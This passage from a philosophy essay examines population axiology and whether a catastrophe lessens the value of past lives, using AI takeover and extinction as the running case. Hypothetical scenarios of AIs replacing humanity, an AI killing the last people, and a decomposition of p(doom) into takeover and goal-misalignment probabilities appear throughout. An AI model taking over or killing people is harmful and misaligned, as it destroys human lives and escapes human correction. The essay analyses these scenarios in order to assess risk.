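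This matters for the usual argument for delaying advanced AI, which is that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much future value that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a long delay. Critics reply that an asteroid might leave nothing behind, but an AI takeover could leave a thriving civilisation. They argue that most of the value would then survive, if everyone's welfare counts equally. They conclude that people who still consider the takeover an existential catastrophe must be relying on something other than utilitarianism, probably a preference for the human species.

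A utilitarian can answer that the AIs might not be conscious, or might live badly. If there is only an even chance that they are conscious, and their civilisation is worth nothing if they aren't, its expected value is 440 and the takeover reduces expected value by 460. A conservative can object to the takeover even if the AIs are certain to flourish. This non-utilitarian objection need not rest on a preference for a species. If AIs had come first and built a good civilisation, and biological humans were about to replace them, someone who favours humans would welcome the change, whereas a conservative would want to keep the AIs.

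If K is 60, the conservative counts the takeover as a loss of 80 units instead of 20, leaving aside the badness of the deaths. Greaves accepts that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could in principle make an event an existential catastrophe. Here, that loss would have to be very large. Painless extinction would also destroy the existing things, so the loss from it would be 900 + K. The loss from the takeover would be more than half of that only if K were greater than 860. A conservative could still think the takeover was a terrible wrong without accepting such a high figure.

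Nebel's view gives no reason to create AIs for their own sake. But once AIs exist and are worth caring about, the conservative has to grant that they too have a claim to be kept, and that destroying them to bring humanity back would also be a loss. Nebel thinks we would have reason to destroy a fake of a lost book by Aristotle if that would restore the original, but conscious AIs with lives of their own would be much harder to dismiss as fakes.

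The conservative view also gives a reason against delaying advanced AI. If it would cure diseases, some people alive today will die because it arrives late, and they are as irreplaceable as the people an AI takeover would kill.

A slower transition raises the question of whether AIs would replace humanity or continue it. Frick leaves open what humanity's survival consists in. *‘Humanity’* points out that most people don't think humanity is simply everyone now alive, and that they often talk about it as something independent of its members. Greaves doesn't think it would matter in itself if our descendants evolved into another species. If people gradually merged with machines and kept their languages, friendships and unfinished projects, a conservative might find little to regret. An AI civilisation that began by killing everyone would be much harder to call a continuation of humanity, even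 if it preserved the libraries.

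## Population theories on which past lives change the worth of future ones

If conservatives are right, how bad a catastrophe is depends partly on what exists when it happens. On some population axiologies, it also depends on how many people lived and died long before it, and on how well they lived. A catastrophe cannot take away the welfare those people had, but their lives can affect how good it would be for more people to live.

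Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that these theories compare outcomes that run from the remote past to the remote future, so the population includes the ancient dead.

### Four views and what they do with the past

Suppose 100 people have lived so far. If humanity survives, another 900 will live, with an average lifetime welfare of 12, where zero is the border of a life worth living. Extinction would not shorten anyone's life, so the only difference is that the 900 would never exist.

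N is the number of people who ever live, and W is their average welfare. The table gives the value of a history on four views, and the value that survival adds if the average welfare of past lives was 10 or 13. Each row has its own units, so amounts can be compared only within a row.

| View | Value of a history | Survival adds, past average 10 | Survival adds, past average 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
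| Total | N × W | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Critical-level, with c = 5 | N × (W − c) | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Average | W | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Variable-value, with g(N) = N/(N + 1,000) | W × g(N) | 4.99 | 4.87 |

On the total view, the past lives count the same either way, so survival adds 900 × 12. The past lives also make no difference on a critical-level view, because each life adds its own welfare minus the critical level c, no matter who else lives. A critical level of 13 would make survival bad regardless of the past lives.

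On the average view, whether survival is good can depend on how well past people lived. If 100 past lives averaged 10 and survival would add 900 lives averaging 12, survival would raise the overall average from 10 to 11.8 (11,800 / 1,000). If the past lives averaged 13, the same future would lower the average from 13 to 12.1 (12,100 / 1,000). Extinction would then be better on this view, even though all 900 people would have had good lives and nobody else would have been worse off.

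In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) define separability for people rather than periods. Let Z be a group of people who exist whatever we choose. A view is separable if adding Z to both populations X and Y never changes which is better, so we can ignore Z when comparing X and Y. The total and critical-level views are separable, but the average and variable-value views, which Ord's framework excludes, aren't.

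Philosophers have looked for alternatives to the total view mainly because of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, the total view ranks some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living as better. The average view avoids this, but it oddly implies that adding a happy person can make things worse.

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. The function g rises as more people live, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. While the population is small, an extra life adds almost as much value as it would on the total view, but once g is nearly flat, only the average matters.

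How much the past matters therefore depends on how soon g levels off. With the function in the table, survival is good in both cases. With g(N) = N/(N + 1), which is almost flat after the first hundred people, survival adds 1.89 if past lives averaged 10 and subtracts 0.78 if they averaged 13. The number of past lives also matters. If everyone's welfare is 12 and 10,000 people have lived rather than 100, the value of survival under the table's function falls from about 4.9 to 0.08, because past lives have already supplied most of the value that a larger population can add.

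Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, give a reason to think that g can't level off early. If the future will be vast and most people in it will have much better lives than anyone today, most readers will still think that adding one more happy present-day professor, with no effect on anyone else, wouldn't make history worse. But her life would be below average, so it would lower W. To make up for that, g must still be rising appreciably even when the population is enormous.

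A view that satisfies this condition is close to the total view, so past lives would make little difference on it. It also ranks many huge populations of people with barely good lives above smaller, much happier ones, a result that variable-value views were supposed to avoid. Someone could instead accept that the professor's life makes history slightly worse, though that is hard to believe.

### Egyptology

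Suppose the people in the example believe that past lives averaged 10, and are deciding whether to have children. Archaeologists then discover that the ancients were far happier than anyone had thought, and that the past average is 13. On the average view, this discovery changes having children from a good idea to a bad one, even though the children would be just as happy and would have no effect on the ancients. It would also change humanity's extinction from a loss to an improvement.

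In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023), Tarsney, Geruso and Spears trace this objection to a 1981 paper by Jeff McMahan. Parfit added the example of the ancient Egyptians in 1984, writing that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

The objection is persuasive, but it doesn't show that other people's welfare is always irrelevant. Tarsney and colleagues give the example of an egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad between people who trade with one another or share a political community. This egalitarian might regret the birth of a child who would be much worse off than everyone nearby. Some people will disagree, but the child at least has a connection to the neighbours that it doesn't have to the Egyptians.

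Someone who thinks that no life should ever affect the value of adding another can go further. With a few more assumptions, such as that it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare, complete separability leads to a family of views that includes the total view, critical-level views and prioritarianism. (Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.)

### Adding up the averages of generations

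Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to keep what is attractive about averages while getting rid of the Egyptians. The idea is to divide history into periods, such as years, and to take the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each one. The value of history is the sum of these averages:

V = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

where a₁ is the average for people born in the first period, and so on.

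Suppose the 100 past people in the example were all born in one period, and the 900 future people would be born over nine later ones. Survival then adds 9 × 12 = 108, whether the past lives averaged 10 or 13. Extinction is a serious loss, because each missing generation would have added its own average. A generation's size doesn't matter, so nine generations of one person each would also add 108. This fits Grill's view that the number of future people is unimportant as long as humanity continues and there are enough people for rich and varied lives.

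Counting each life only in its birth period is better than counting it in every year it lasts, though it may look arbitrary. Suppose two people are born in the same year. The first lives for 80 years and has a lifetime welfare of 90. The second can live for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with a lifetime welfare of 48. If we average the lifetime welfare of the people alive in each year and add up the averages, the sum is 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if they die at 70. An early death that benefits nobody would therefore count as an improvement. If we count lives only at birth, dying early can't raise the sum in this way.

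Adding up averages also has the uncomfortable implication that a humanity with average welfare of 1,000 for 5 million years would be no better than one with average welfare of 1 for 5 billion years. Thomas Hurka, who also devised the variable-value views, made this kind of objection in the 1980s. Grill accepts the result in order to value humanity's survival, and suggests that anyone who can't accept it could give extra weight to high averages.

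Tarsney and colleagues reply that the view avoids the Egyptology objection only if we take it literally. Being born at the same time seems no more relevant than being born on the same planet. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the happiness of Egyptians born in the same year as the child, though she could never learn that they existed. If animals count, prospective parents might do well to avoid a year when billions of cicadas hatch, because a happy child would do less to raise the average of such a large cohort.

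Grill partly concedes the point. It seems wrong that helping someone alive today should matter half as much if the population turns out to be twice as large as we thought. But if we set up a trust fund for someone born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be born that year as we expected, Grill finds it plausible that the benefit is worth half as much. Few people are likely to share this intuition. The future beneficiary gets the same money and the same happiness in either case.

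Special relativity poses another problem, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. If humanity had distant neighbours, there might be no objective fact about who was born in the same period as whom, and so no objective fact about how good history was.

The most damaging objection involves only three people, who exist in every outcome in the table. The numbers give each person's lifetime welfare.

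| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 21 and 31 | 11 | 26 + 11 = 37 |
| Outcome B | 30 | 20 and 10 | 30 + 15 = 45 |

In outcome B, the person whose welfare was 21 is born later, and everyone has one unit less. Both averages go up, because this person was below average in period 1 and is above average in period 2. The sum therefore ranks B above A although all three people are worse off. (The "Okies" of the paper's title come from a joke by Will Rogers that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.)

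This problem seems fatal to the view. The ordinary average view avoids it, because making everyone worse off always lowers the average when the same people exist in both outcomes. Someone who values averages and also regards extinction as a loss may therefore do better to keep the ordinary view and look more carefully at how many people have already lived.

### When the average view behaves like a critical-level view

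Suppose m people exist whatever we choose, with an average welfare of b. These people are the background population. One of our options would add n more people with an average welfare of w. The average for everyone would then be

(mb + nw)/(m + n)

Subtracting b gives the change that the new people make:

n(w − b)/(m + n)

This is exact. If n is very small compared with m, then m + n is almost the same as m, and the change is approximately

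n(w − b)/m

Every option has the same m, so dividing by it doesn't change how the options rank. Ranking them by the average therefore gives the same order as ranking them by n(w − b), which is the formula for a critical-level view with critical level b.

When the background population is small, the two views can disagree sharply. Suppose its average welfare is 10 and we can add either 100 excellent lives at welfare 20 or 900 good lives at welfare 12. With a critical level of 10, the excellent lives are worth 100 × 10 = 1,000 and the good lives are worth 900 × 2 = 1,800. The next table shows the overall average after each addition.

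| Background population | After adding 100 lives at 20 | After adding 900 lives at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 11.8 |
| 900 | 11 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10.099 | 10.165 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0010 | 10.0018 |

With a background population of 100, the average view strongly favours adding the excellent lives. At 900, it rates the two additions equally, and above that it favours the larger group, as the critical-level view does. By a million, the ratio between the two gains is also close to the critical-level view's 10 to 18.

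Tarsney and Thomas prove that this always happens. Write V(X) and V(Y) for the critical-level values of two possible additions, X and Y, with the critical level at the background average, and |X| and |Y| for the number of people in each. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), the average view also prefers X as soon as

m > [|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)]

In the example, X is the larger group, and the threshold is (900 × 1,000 − 100 × 1,800)/800 = 900.

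The result holds only for finite populations, and the background size it requires depends on the options, so no single background is large enough for every choice. If the critical-level view ranks two options equally, the result doesn't determine how the average view ranks them. Variable-value views also come to agree with a critical-level view when the background is large enough, but there is no general formula for the required size, because g can stay almost linear up to any population size before levelling off.

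Many egalitarian views similarly converge with some form of prioritarianism. One exception gives each person less weight the more people are worse off than they are, with weights that shrink towards zero. Given a large background population, this view can imply that adding one excellent life is so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it seems crazy.

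### How many lives are in the background

About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and fewer than 10 billion are alive today. If only human lives count, the background population is larger than the present generation but tiny compared with the number of people who might live in the future.

If animals count, the number of past lives is far larger. There are at least 10¹¹ wild mammals today. Tarsney and Thomas assume that there were at least as many throughout the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that at least one in ten died each year. That gives a minimum of 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. For comparison, if ten billion people lived in every century for the next billion years, the total would be 10¹⁷ people.

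A mouse arguably shouldn't count as much as a person. Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one-fiftieth, which would still give past mammals a weighted total of about 10¹⁶. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex reduces the total to about 10¹³, about a thousand times the present human population.

The background can include more than past lives. Most of our choices will hardly affect how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, even if they affect which animals are born. We also don't know whether there are populous civilisations in parts of the universe that we can never reach. If there are, the background could be larger than any population humanity might have in the future.

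A supporter of the average view might prefer to leave out past lives and average only over lives that our choices could still affect. Starting the count at the present changes how the average view ranks outcomes, though not how the total view does. It can also make survival and extinction impossible to compare, because a future with nobody in it has no average.

Ignoring the past also puts people who hold the same view in conflict. Tarsney and Thomas describe a case in which an earlier planner can create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will be dead when a later planner decides, or one person with a welfare of −1, who will live after that decision. The later planner then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

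If the earlier planner creates the person at 0, the later planner ignores that life and chooses the one person at 6, so the average by her count is 3. If she creates the person at −1, he chooses the three people at 5 because more people dilute the misery, and the average by her count is 3.5. She therefore creates the miserable person on purpose, although both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 by her count and 5 by his.

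### Why a large past can make extinction matter more

The average view is supposed to make humanity's survival less important than the total view does, because a future with a million times as many people needn't have higher average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas show that a large background population can reverse this, and they credit Carl Shulman with sketching much the same argument in a 2014 blog post.

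They ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the probability of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future. They assume that the present generation has 10¹⁰ people with an average welfare of 1, that 10¹⁷ future people would have an average welfare of 2, that the background average is 0, and that the probability of catastrophe is one half. The table shows how much that probability would have to fall to justify giving up 2 per cent of present welfare.

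| View | Background population | Reduction in risk worth 2% of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 1 in 100 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 1 in 200,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |
| Critical-level, with c = 0 | any | 1 in a billion |

With no background lives, the present generation would make up all of history if the catastrophe happened, so its welfare would strongly affect the average. With 10¹³ lives in the background, the present generation can hardly affect the average, but the much larger future still can. Here, a larger background makes extinction matter more, but doubling the size of the future makes almost no difference. With 10²⁰ lives in the background, even the future is a small addition, so the value of survival is roughly proportional to the number of people who would live.

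The result therefore depends heavily on whether animals count. If the background contains only 10¹¹ past humans and the other assumptions stay the same, the same formula gives a reduction of about 1 in 2,100. The case for reducing the risk is still much stronger than with no background, but this figure is far from the critical-level one.

The average welfare of the background population matters as well as its size. Most small animals die young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If so, nearly any future of people with lives worth living would raise the average. But if the background were mostly alien civilisations happier than we will ever be, a good human future would lower the average, and extinction would be far better by this measure.

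This also weakens one of the main reasons for holding the average view. If the background population is very large and its lives are at zero, the average view ranks adding enough barely good lives above adding a smaller number of wonderful ones. If the background population is very large and happy, the view sometimes ranks adding miserable lives above adding a larger number of moderately good ones. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as counterintuitive as the Repugnant Conclusion. They also point out that total utilitarians in another galaxy could manipulate us by creating vast numbers of creatures with lives close to zero. If we held the average view and learned of this, we would have to act almost as total utilitarians do.

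Convergence shows how to trade one effect on average welfare against another, but it leaves open how much the average should matter compared with everything else. With 10²⁰ lives at zero welfare in the background, humanity's survival raises the average by only about 0.002. That is far more than the present generation could achieve by improving its own welfare, but it is still a small amount of average welfare. Someone who also cares about keeping promises or helping friends might conclude that the average isn't worth bothering about.

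Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, reach a similar practical conclusion without relying on past lives. They consider people who are unsure which population axiology is true and who weigh each one's ranking by how likely they think it is to be true. As the number of lives at stake grows, these people should increasingly choose what the total and critical-level views recommend, even if they think those views are probably false. Unlike the convergence result, this argument requires a way to compare amounts of average welfare with amounts of total welfare.

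### Dependence on the past is not cancellation

On the average view, how bad extinction is depends on past lives, but extinction doesn't make those lives any worse. If the 100 past people had an average welfare of 13, they had it whether or not anyone came after them. Survival would reduce each past life's share of the average from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

A happier past makes a catastrophe worse if catastrophes cancel past value, but less bad on the average view. Suppose, as the earlier accounting device allows, that a catastrophe cancels half of the welfare people have already had. If past welfare adds up to 1,000, the total loss is 10,800 + 500 = 11,300. If it adds up to 1,300, the loss rises to 11,450. On the average view, extinction lowers average welfare by 1.8 when past lives averaged 10, but raises it by 0.9 when they averaged 13. No cancelled share between 0 and 1 can make the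 loss shrink as past welfare rises.

An analyst who holds the average view therefore has no reason to value a good century less because everyone died at the end of it. The people who lived then count with all the welfare they had, and if they were happier than those who came before, they permanently raised the average. Unlike a supporter of the total view, the analyst needs to know the number of background lives and how well they went.

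## Whether a later event can lower the value of an earlier one

In the main example, the attack that ends the good century also takes away 900 units of future value. This makes it hard to tell whether people who think the century is worth less are reacting to the attack itself or to the lost future value. A better test would compare two endings that take away no future value.

### Two ways to die on the same night

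Suppose two civilisations have the same history until midnight on a certain day, and each has realised 150 units of value. In both, people freely stopped having children long ago, and the last hundred are so frail that they would all die in their sleep that night. In the first civilisation they do. In the second, a random fault makes the AI that looks after them kill them all painlessly, a few seconds before their hearts would have stopped. It doesn't touch the libraries or the paintings. (The fault has to be random, because an AI that had plotted for years would make the histories differ before midnight.)

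Neither civilisation had any remaining value and nobody suffered, so anyone who ranks one history above the other must think that how a civilisation ends matters in itself.

Most of the positions rank the two histories equally. If later destruction doesn't reduce value already realised, each history is worth 150. Every population axiology discussed so far also ranks them equally, because both histories contain the same people with the same welfare. A conservative would too, because nothing ended noticeably sooner than it would have anyway.

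More surprisingly, most of the arguments for the undermining view also imply a tie between the two civilisations. Past sacrifices produced the same amount of good in both, and any project left unfinished in one was also unfinished in the other. Scheffler's worry about having no successors applies equally to both. So these arguments are about how much comes afterwards, although they seemed to be about destruction.

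There are exceptions. Suppose a team of engineers, long dead, had devoted their careers to making sure this AI would never kill anyone. They succeeded in the first civilisation and failed in the second, so on an account like Portmore's their lives may have gone less well in the second. Someone who agrees with Velleman might also think the second history is a worse story, though a few seconds give little reason to think so.

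Someone can rank the second history lower without thinking that its good century was worth less. They might assign the killing its own value of −1, dated to midnight. Doubling the century's value would distinguish the two views, as it did for the conservative's separate loss. The killing would still subtract 1 unit, but a catastrophe that cancelled half of all realised value would remove 125 units instead of 75.

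It is hard to believe that a random fault in the last few seconds of a long history could lower its value by 75 units. The case is artificial because it leaves out the pain and the lost future, which an estimate already counts separately, so its artificiality is a weak reason for a defender of cancellation to call our reactions unreliable.

### Every history ends

Every civilisation will end eventually. If any ending cancelled the value of what came before it, whether or not anyone caused it, every history would be worth nothing, as in Johnston's Ponzi scheme, and nobody's choices could make one history better than another.

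Partial cancellation avoids this problem, but it can affect a decision only if some endings cancel more value than others. Suppose every history loses 40 per cent of its value when it ends, however it ends. The fast roll-out of the AI is then worth 0.6 × 870 = 522, and the slow one 0.6 × 830 = 498. The fast one is still better by the same proportion.

Perhaps an ending cancels earlier value only if it is premature. We find it worse when someone dies at 20 than at 90, partly because we know roughly how long people live, but nobody knows how long a civilisation normally lasts. We could instead call an ending premature to the extent that more good would otherwise have followed. The share of realised value it cancels would then equal the share of the history's possible value it prevents. In the main example, the attack prevents 900 of a possible 1,050 units, or about 86 per cent, so the 150 units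 of realised value fall to about 21.

But if later ages would have added 9,000 units, the same 150 would count as only about 2.5. It is strange that the happiness of people who died in year forty would be worth less because their distant descendants could have been better off. The rule would also reward people for ruining their own prospects. People who knew they couldn't stop the attack could secretly waste resources that only later ages would have used. If this reduced the lost future from 900 units to 50, the value of their past would rise from about 21 to 112.5.

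Violent endings do not seem to cancel earlier value any more than nonviolent ones do. Violence is bad, but the estimate already counts its pain and terror separately. Suppose two women each live eighty happy years. One dies of a stroke, and a burglar kills the other on the day she would have died of a stroke anyway. The murder is terrible, but few of us would conclude that it made her childhood less good.

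Even if it matters that somebody did wrong, or that the civilisation built the thing that killed it, an analyst can recognise this without reducing the value of anyone's happy years.

### Depending on the future

The quick argument that nobody can change the past, so nothing that happens later can affect its value, does not refute the undermining view.

Suppose that in year 30 of the good century an astronomer predicts that a comet will return in year 80. The comet's later path determines whether her prediction is right, but it has no effect on what she wrote. The philosopher George Pitcher gave a grimmer example. If the world blew up under the next American president, the current one would already be the second-to-last, even though the explosion would not have affected the past.

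Value could depend on later events in the same way. If the astronomer's prediction is a greater achievement when it is correct, then the comet's return makes her work more valuable than it would have been if the comet had broken up on the way. This involves no backward causation, so anyone who rejects the undermining view needs a different argument.

It does follow that it is misleading to speak of "destroying" past value. If the attack halves the worth of the good century, then the century was worth only 50 units all along, rather than losing 50 at midnight. An observer who recorded 100 on the last evening made an unavoidable mistake. If she had known there was a 20 per cent chance of an attack, she should have put the century's expected value at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, even though people had already finished living it.

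Only some kinds of value can plausibly depend on later events. Later events partly determine whether a prediction is correct, a promise is kept or an institution lasts, but not how much someone enjoyed a dinner in year 40. If achievements make up 10 of the 150 units, as in the earlier illustration, even an attack that made them all worthless would cancel less than 7 per cent of realised value.

### Whether success can make past suffering less bad

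Suppose the century had instead been one of famine and slavery, worth −100. If a catastrophe cancels half the value of whatever came before it, it also cancels half of this suffering, so killing everyone makes the past 50 units better. Hardly anyone would believe this. A defender of cancellation therefore has to say that catastrophes cancel only good things, and explain why they don't also cancel bad ones.

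Relational value offers a partial explanation. The marsh workers' effort wasn't wasted, because their descendants lived there in good health, but it would have been if the marshes had flooded again a year later. Good outcomes can therefore make an earlier effort more worthwhile, just as bad ones can make it less so. But the workers who caught malaria had the same fever whether or not the drainage succeeded.

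The net gain of 20 units from the drainage already reflects how well it turned out. An analyst who also reduced the workers' sacrifice from 5 units to 2 would count some of the success twice.

The idea that later success makes suffering itself less bad is also convenient for tyrants. A government that enslaved one generation to enrich the next could claim that the riches made the slaves' lives less terrible in retrospect. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan refuses to accept a future harmony that requires the torture of a single child. The idea is more plausible within one life, where the person who suffered can also enjoy the result.

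### Whether the past has to exist

Another reason to discount the good century is that it's over. Once everyone is dead, none of the happiness exists any more, so it may seem odd to say that the history is still worth 150.

Philosophers disagree about whether the past exists. Presentists think that only the present exists, while eternalists think that all times are equally real. To an eternalist, the good century exists at its own dates, much as Rome exists when we're in London, and the later attack can't remove it. An eternalist can therefore compare two histories by adding up all the value in each, as Ord does with the area under his curve.

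Presentism can't explain why destruction in particular would reduce the worth of what came before. For a presentist, only traces of the century exist after the attack, but the century would be just as much in the past if another good century had followed it. The two civilisations in the midnight test are also equally gone the next morning.

Presentists also think that the future doesn't exist. If they counted only what exists, they would have to ignore the lost 900 units along with the realised 150. They would also have to say that a planet where people had flourished for a million years was, after life there had ended, no better than one that had never had any life. They can avoid this by comparing histories according to what was, is and will be the case. Presentists need to explain why it is true that there were dinosaurs, and whatever makes that true could also make it true that people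 once had a very good century. Being forgotten by everyone is different from never having existed, so extinction would not make it as though the dead had never lived, as Anders feared it would.

Fernandes (2018), in *Is the future more valuable than the past?*, describes the growing block view, an intermediate position on which the past and present exist but the future doesn't yet. On this view, the AI can stop people from adding good years to the block but can't remove any already in it.

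The growing block view complicates the idea that value depends on later events. If there are no facts yet about the future, there may be no fact on the last evening about whether the astronomer's longest-range predictions are correct, or about how much her work is worth. For an eternalist, there were always facts about both, even if nobody could have known them. The total value of a complete history is the same on both views.

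### Why the past seems to matter less

People often seem to care less about good and bad things once they are over. In 1959 the philosopher Arthur Prior pointed out that we say "thank goodness that's over" when a painful experience ends, and he took this relief as a clue to the nature of time. If he was right, our feelings might show that value diminishes once it is past.

The best-known experiments on the subject are by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008), who report in *A Wrinkle in Time* that people value future events more than equivalent past ones. In one, participants said how much they should be paid for five hours of data entry. According to Fernandes, the average was $125.04 for work a month in the future and $62.20 for work a month in the past. Participants also awarded an accident victim 42 per cent more when they imagined her suffering as still to come.

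These differences appeared only between groups. When the same people considered both a past and a future event, they valued them equally, which suggests that they saw no good reason to treat them differently. Participants also asked for similar amounts for past and future data entry when a stranger was doing the work. Fernandes argues that this counts against a metaphysical explanation, because if future events are more valuable because they are open, a stranger's future work should be more valuable too. She prefers an evolutionary explanation, in which people feel more strongly about the future because they can usually do something about it.

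The effect may not be real. El Habibi, Chan and colleagues (2022) closely repeated two of the 2008 studies in *Unsuccessful replications and extensions of Temporal Value Asymmetry* and did not find it. FORRT's *A Wrinkle in Time*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, listed no other attempt as of August 2026.

Caruso later worked on a similar experiment with Latham and Miller, reported in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* They asked people how much they, a friend or a stranger should receive for past or future data entry. The 856 people in the analysis didn't give significantly different answers for the past and the future, whoever was doing the work. The experimenters had excluded about half of the original recruits, mostly for failing attention and comprehension checks, so the sample may be unusual. Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate, in *Cognitive Mechanisms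 Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events*, report that changing the size and timing of payoffs can reverse the asymmetry.

Researchers have separately studied when people would prefer an experience to happen. Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unsure whether he had undergone ten hours of painful surgery the day before and forgotten it, or would undergo one hour later that day. He would hope that the ten hours were already over, even though his life would then contain more pain. Philosophers call this preference future bias, and some have suggested that people give past pain no weight.

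The evidence for such an extreme bias is mixed. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, review earlier experiments in which most people, like Parfit, preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future, as long as they would never remember the events. When participants expected their memories to return, they had no clear preference.

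Shardlow and colleagues then asked 325 adults to imagine a disease with two possible treatments. One caused an hour of intense pain that they would later remember, and the other caused ten hours of pain that they would never remember. Some participants imagined that the treatment was still to come, and others that it was over but they couldn't yet recall which one they had received. Of the 163 who imagined the treatment was still to come, 19 preferred the ten forgotten hours, compared with 55 of the 162 who imagined it was over.

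Tense therefore made a difference, but about two-thirds of the second group still preferred the single hour. If they hadn't cared about past pain, they should have chosen the ten hours and avoided the unpleasant memory. Some may have had other motives, such as wanting a complete memory of their lives, and the experiment gave no option to say they were indifferent. But the result suggests that many people care about the amount of pain even after it is over.

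Latham et al. (2020), in *Future bias in action*, surveyed 1,462 people and found significantly less future bias in scenarios where people could affect their own past. This supports the idea that we discount the past largely because we can't affect it. Discounting the past is sensible when planning, but it doesn't make the past any less valuable.

Future bias applies to everything that is over, including good centuries that led to even better ones, so it couldn't justify a special discount for civilisations that come to a bad end. It may help explain why people find the discount tempting. When we imagine standing in the ruins after the attack, all the happiness is behind us, and the good century may seem to matter less simply because we have imagined it as past.

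### What people find bad about extinction

Studies of extinction have mostly asked people about immediate deaths and the lost future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's comparison of a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: a catastrophe that killed nobody, one that killed 80 per cent of people and one that killed everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

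Participants who chose the second step judged extinction to be uniquely bad. Other versions of the question concerned zebras, or a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. In one version the researchers reminded participants that survivors could have a long future, and in another they described that future as a utopia. The study had 1,251 British participants, and a replication had 855 Americans. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

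| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival leads to utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the victims and neglect the long-term future unless something draws their attention to it. Only the American result for sterility didn't differ significantly from the basic version. A smaller group of people who had made existential risk their main cause needed no reminder. Of the 28 in this group who gave the expected ranking in the basic version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

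None of this tests whether the past keeps its value, because the past is the same in all three outcomes. The utopia version comes close, because it alone told participants that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture for ever. That sentence, rather than the promise of a wonderful future, may explain some of the jump from 50 to 77 per cent among British participants.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of people in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each sample said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. The American participants also rated possible reasons why it would be bad, and those they endorsed most strongly included the pain of the people dying, a duty to protect future generations and the loss of all human progress.

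People who cite the loss of human progress as a reason may mean different things by it, as with the loss of the burnt concert hall. Only those who mean that all the effort will have been for nothing might think less of what humanity had already achieved. Researchers could test for this view by describing each of the two civilisations in the midnight test to a different group of participants and asking each group how good the century had been for the people who lived in it.

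## What each view does to estimates of AI risk and to decisions about timing

People who work on AI often sum up their worries in a single number, p(doom), which usually means the probability that AI will cause human extinction. To get an expected loss, an analyst has to multiply this probability by the size of the loss, which depends on when the extinction happens.

### A probability of doom without a date

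In the main example, people would realise one unit of value a year for a thousand years after switching on their AI. The loss would be 1,000 units if an attack came on the first day, 900 if it came at the end of the good century, and 500 if it came after 500 years. If the probability of an attack is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 200, 180 or 100 units respectively, and only 2 units for an attack in year 990.

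Many forecasts include a deadline, such as extinction by 2100. Someone who counts the whole thousand years can estimate the loss fairly precisely from the deadline, because an attack within 75 years would mean a loss of between 925 and 1,000 units. For someone who counts only people alive today, the loss depends heavily on when the attack comes within that period. An attack next year would take nearly all the years those people have left, but by 2099 most of today's adults would have died anyway.

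Two people can also agree on p(doom) and disagree about the dates. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build the number from four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If it arrives, p₂ is the probability that it takes over the important decisions. If it takes over, p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the probability that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then

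p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first term covers immediate extinction and the second covers later extinction. Growiec and Prettner also count permanent disempowerment as doom. If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is 12.5 + 6.25 = 18.75 per cent. If they are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, p(doom) is 9 + 10.5 = 19.5 per cent. Growiec and Prettner use both sets to illustrate opinions that put p(doom) at roughly 20 per cent.

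If the later kind of extinction would happen after 500 years, the expected losses in the main example are about 156 units for the first set of numbers and 143 for the second. The second set has the higher p(doom) but the smaller expected loss, because more of its extinction risk is of the later kind.

An estimate therefore has to go through the possible dates, multiplying the probability of a catastrophe at each date by the loss if it happens then. Write F(t) for the value that remains at time t and R(t) for everything realised by then. If a catastrophe cancels a share λ of realised value, the loss is

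F(t) + λR(t)

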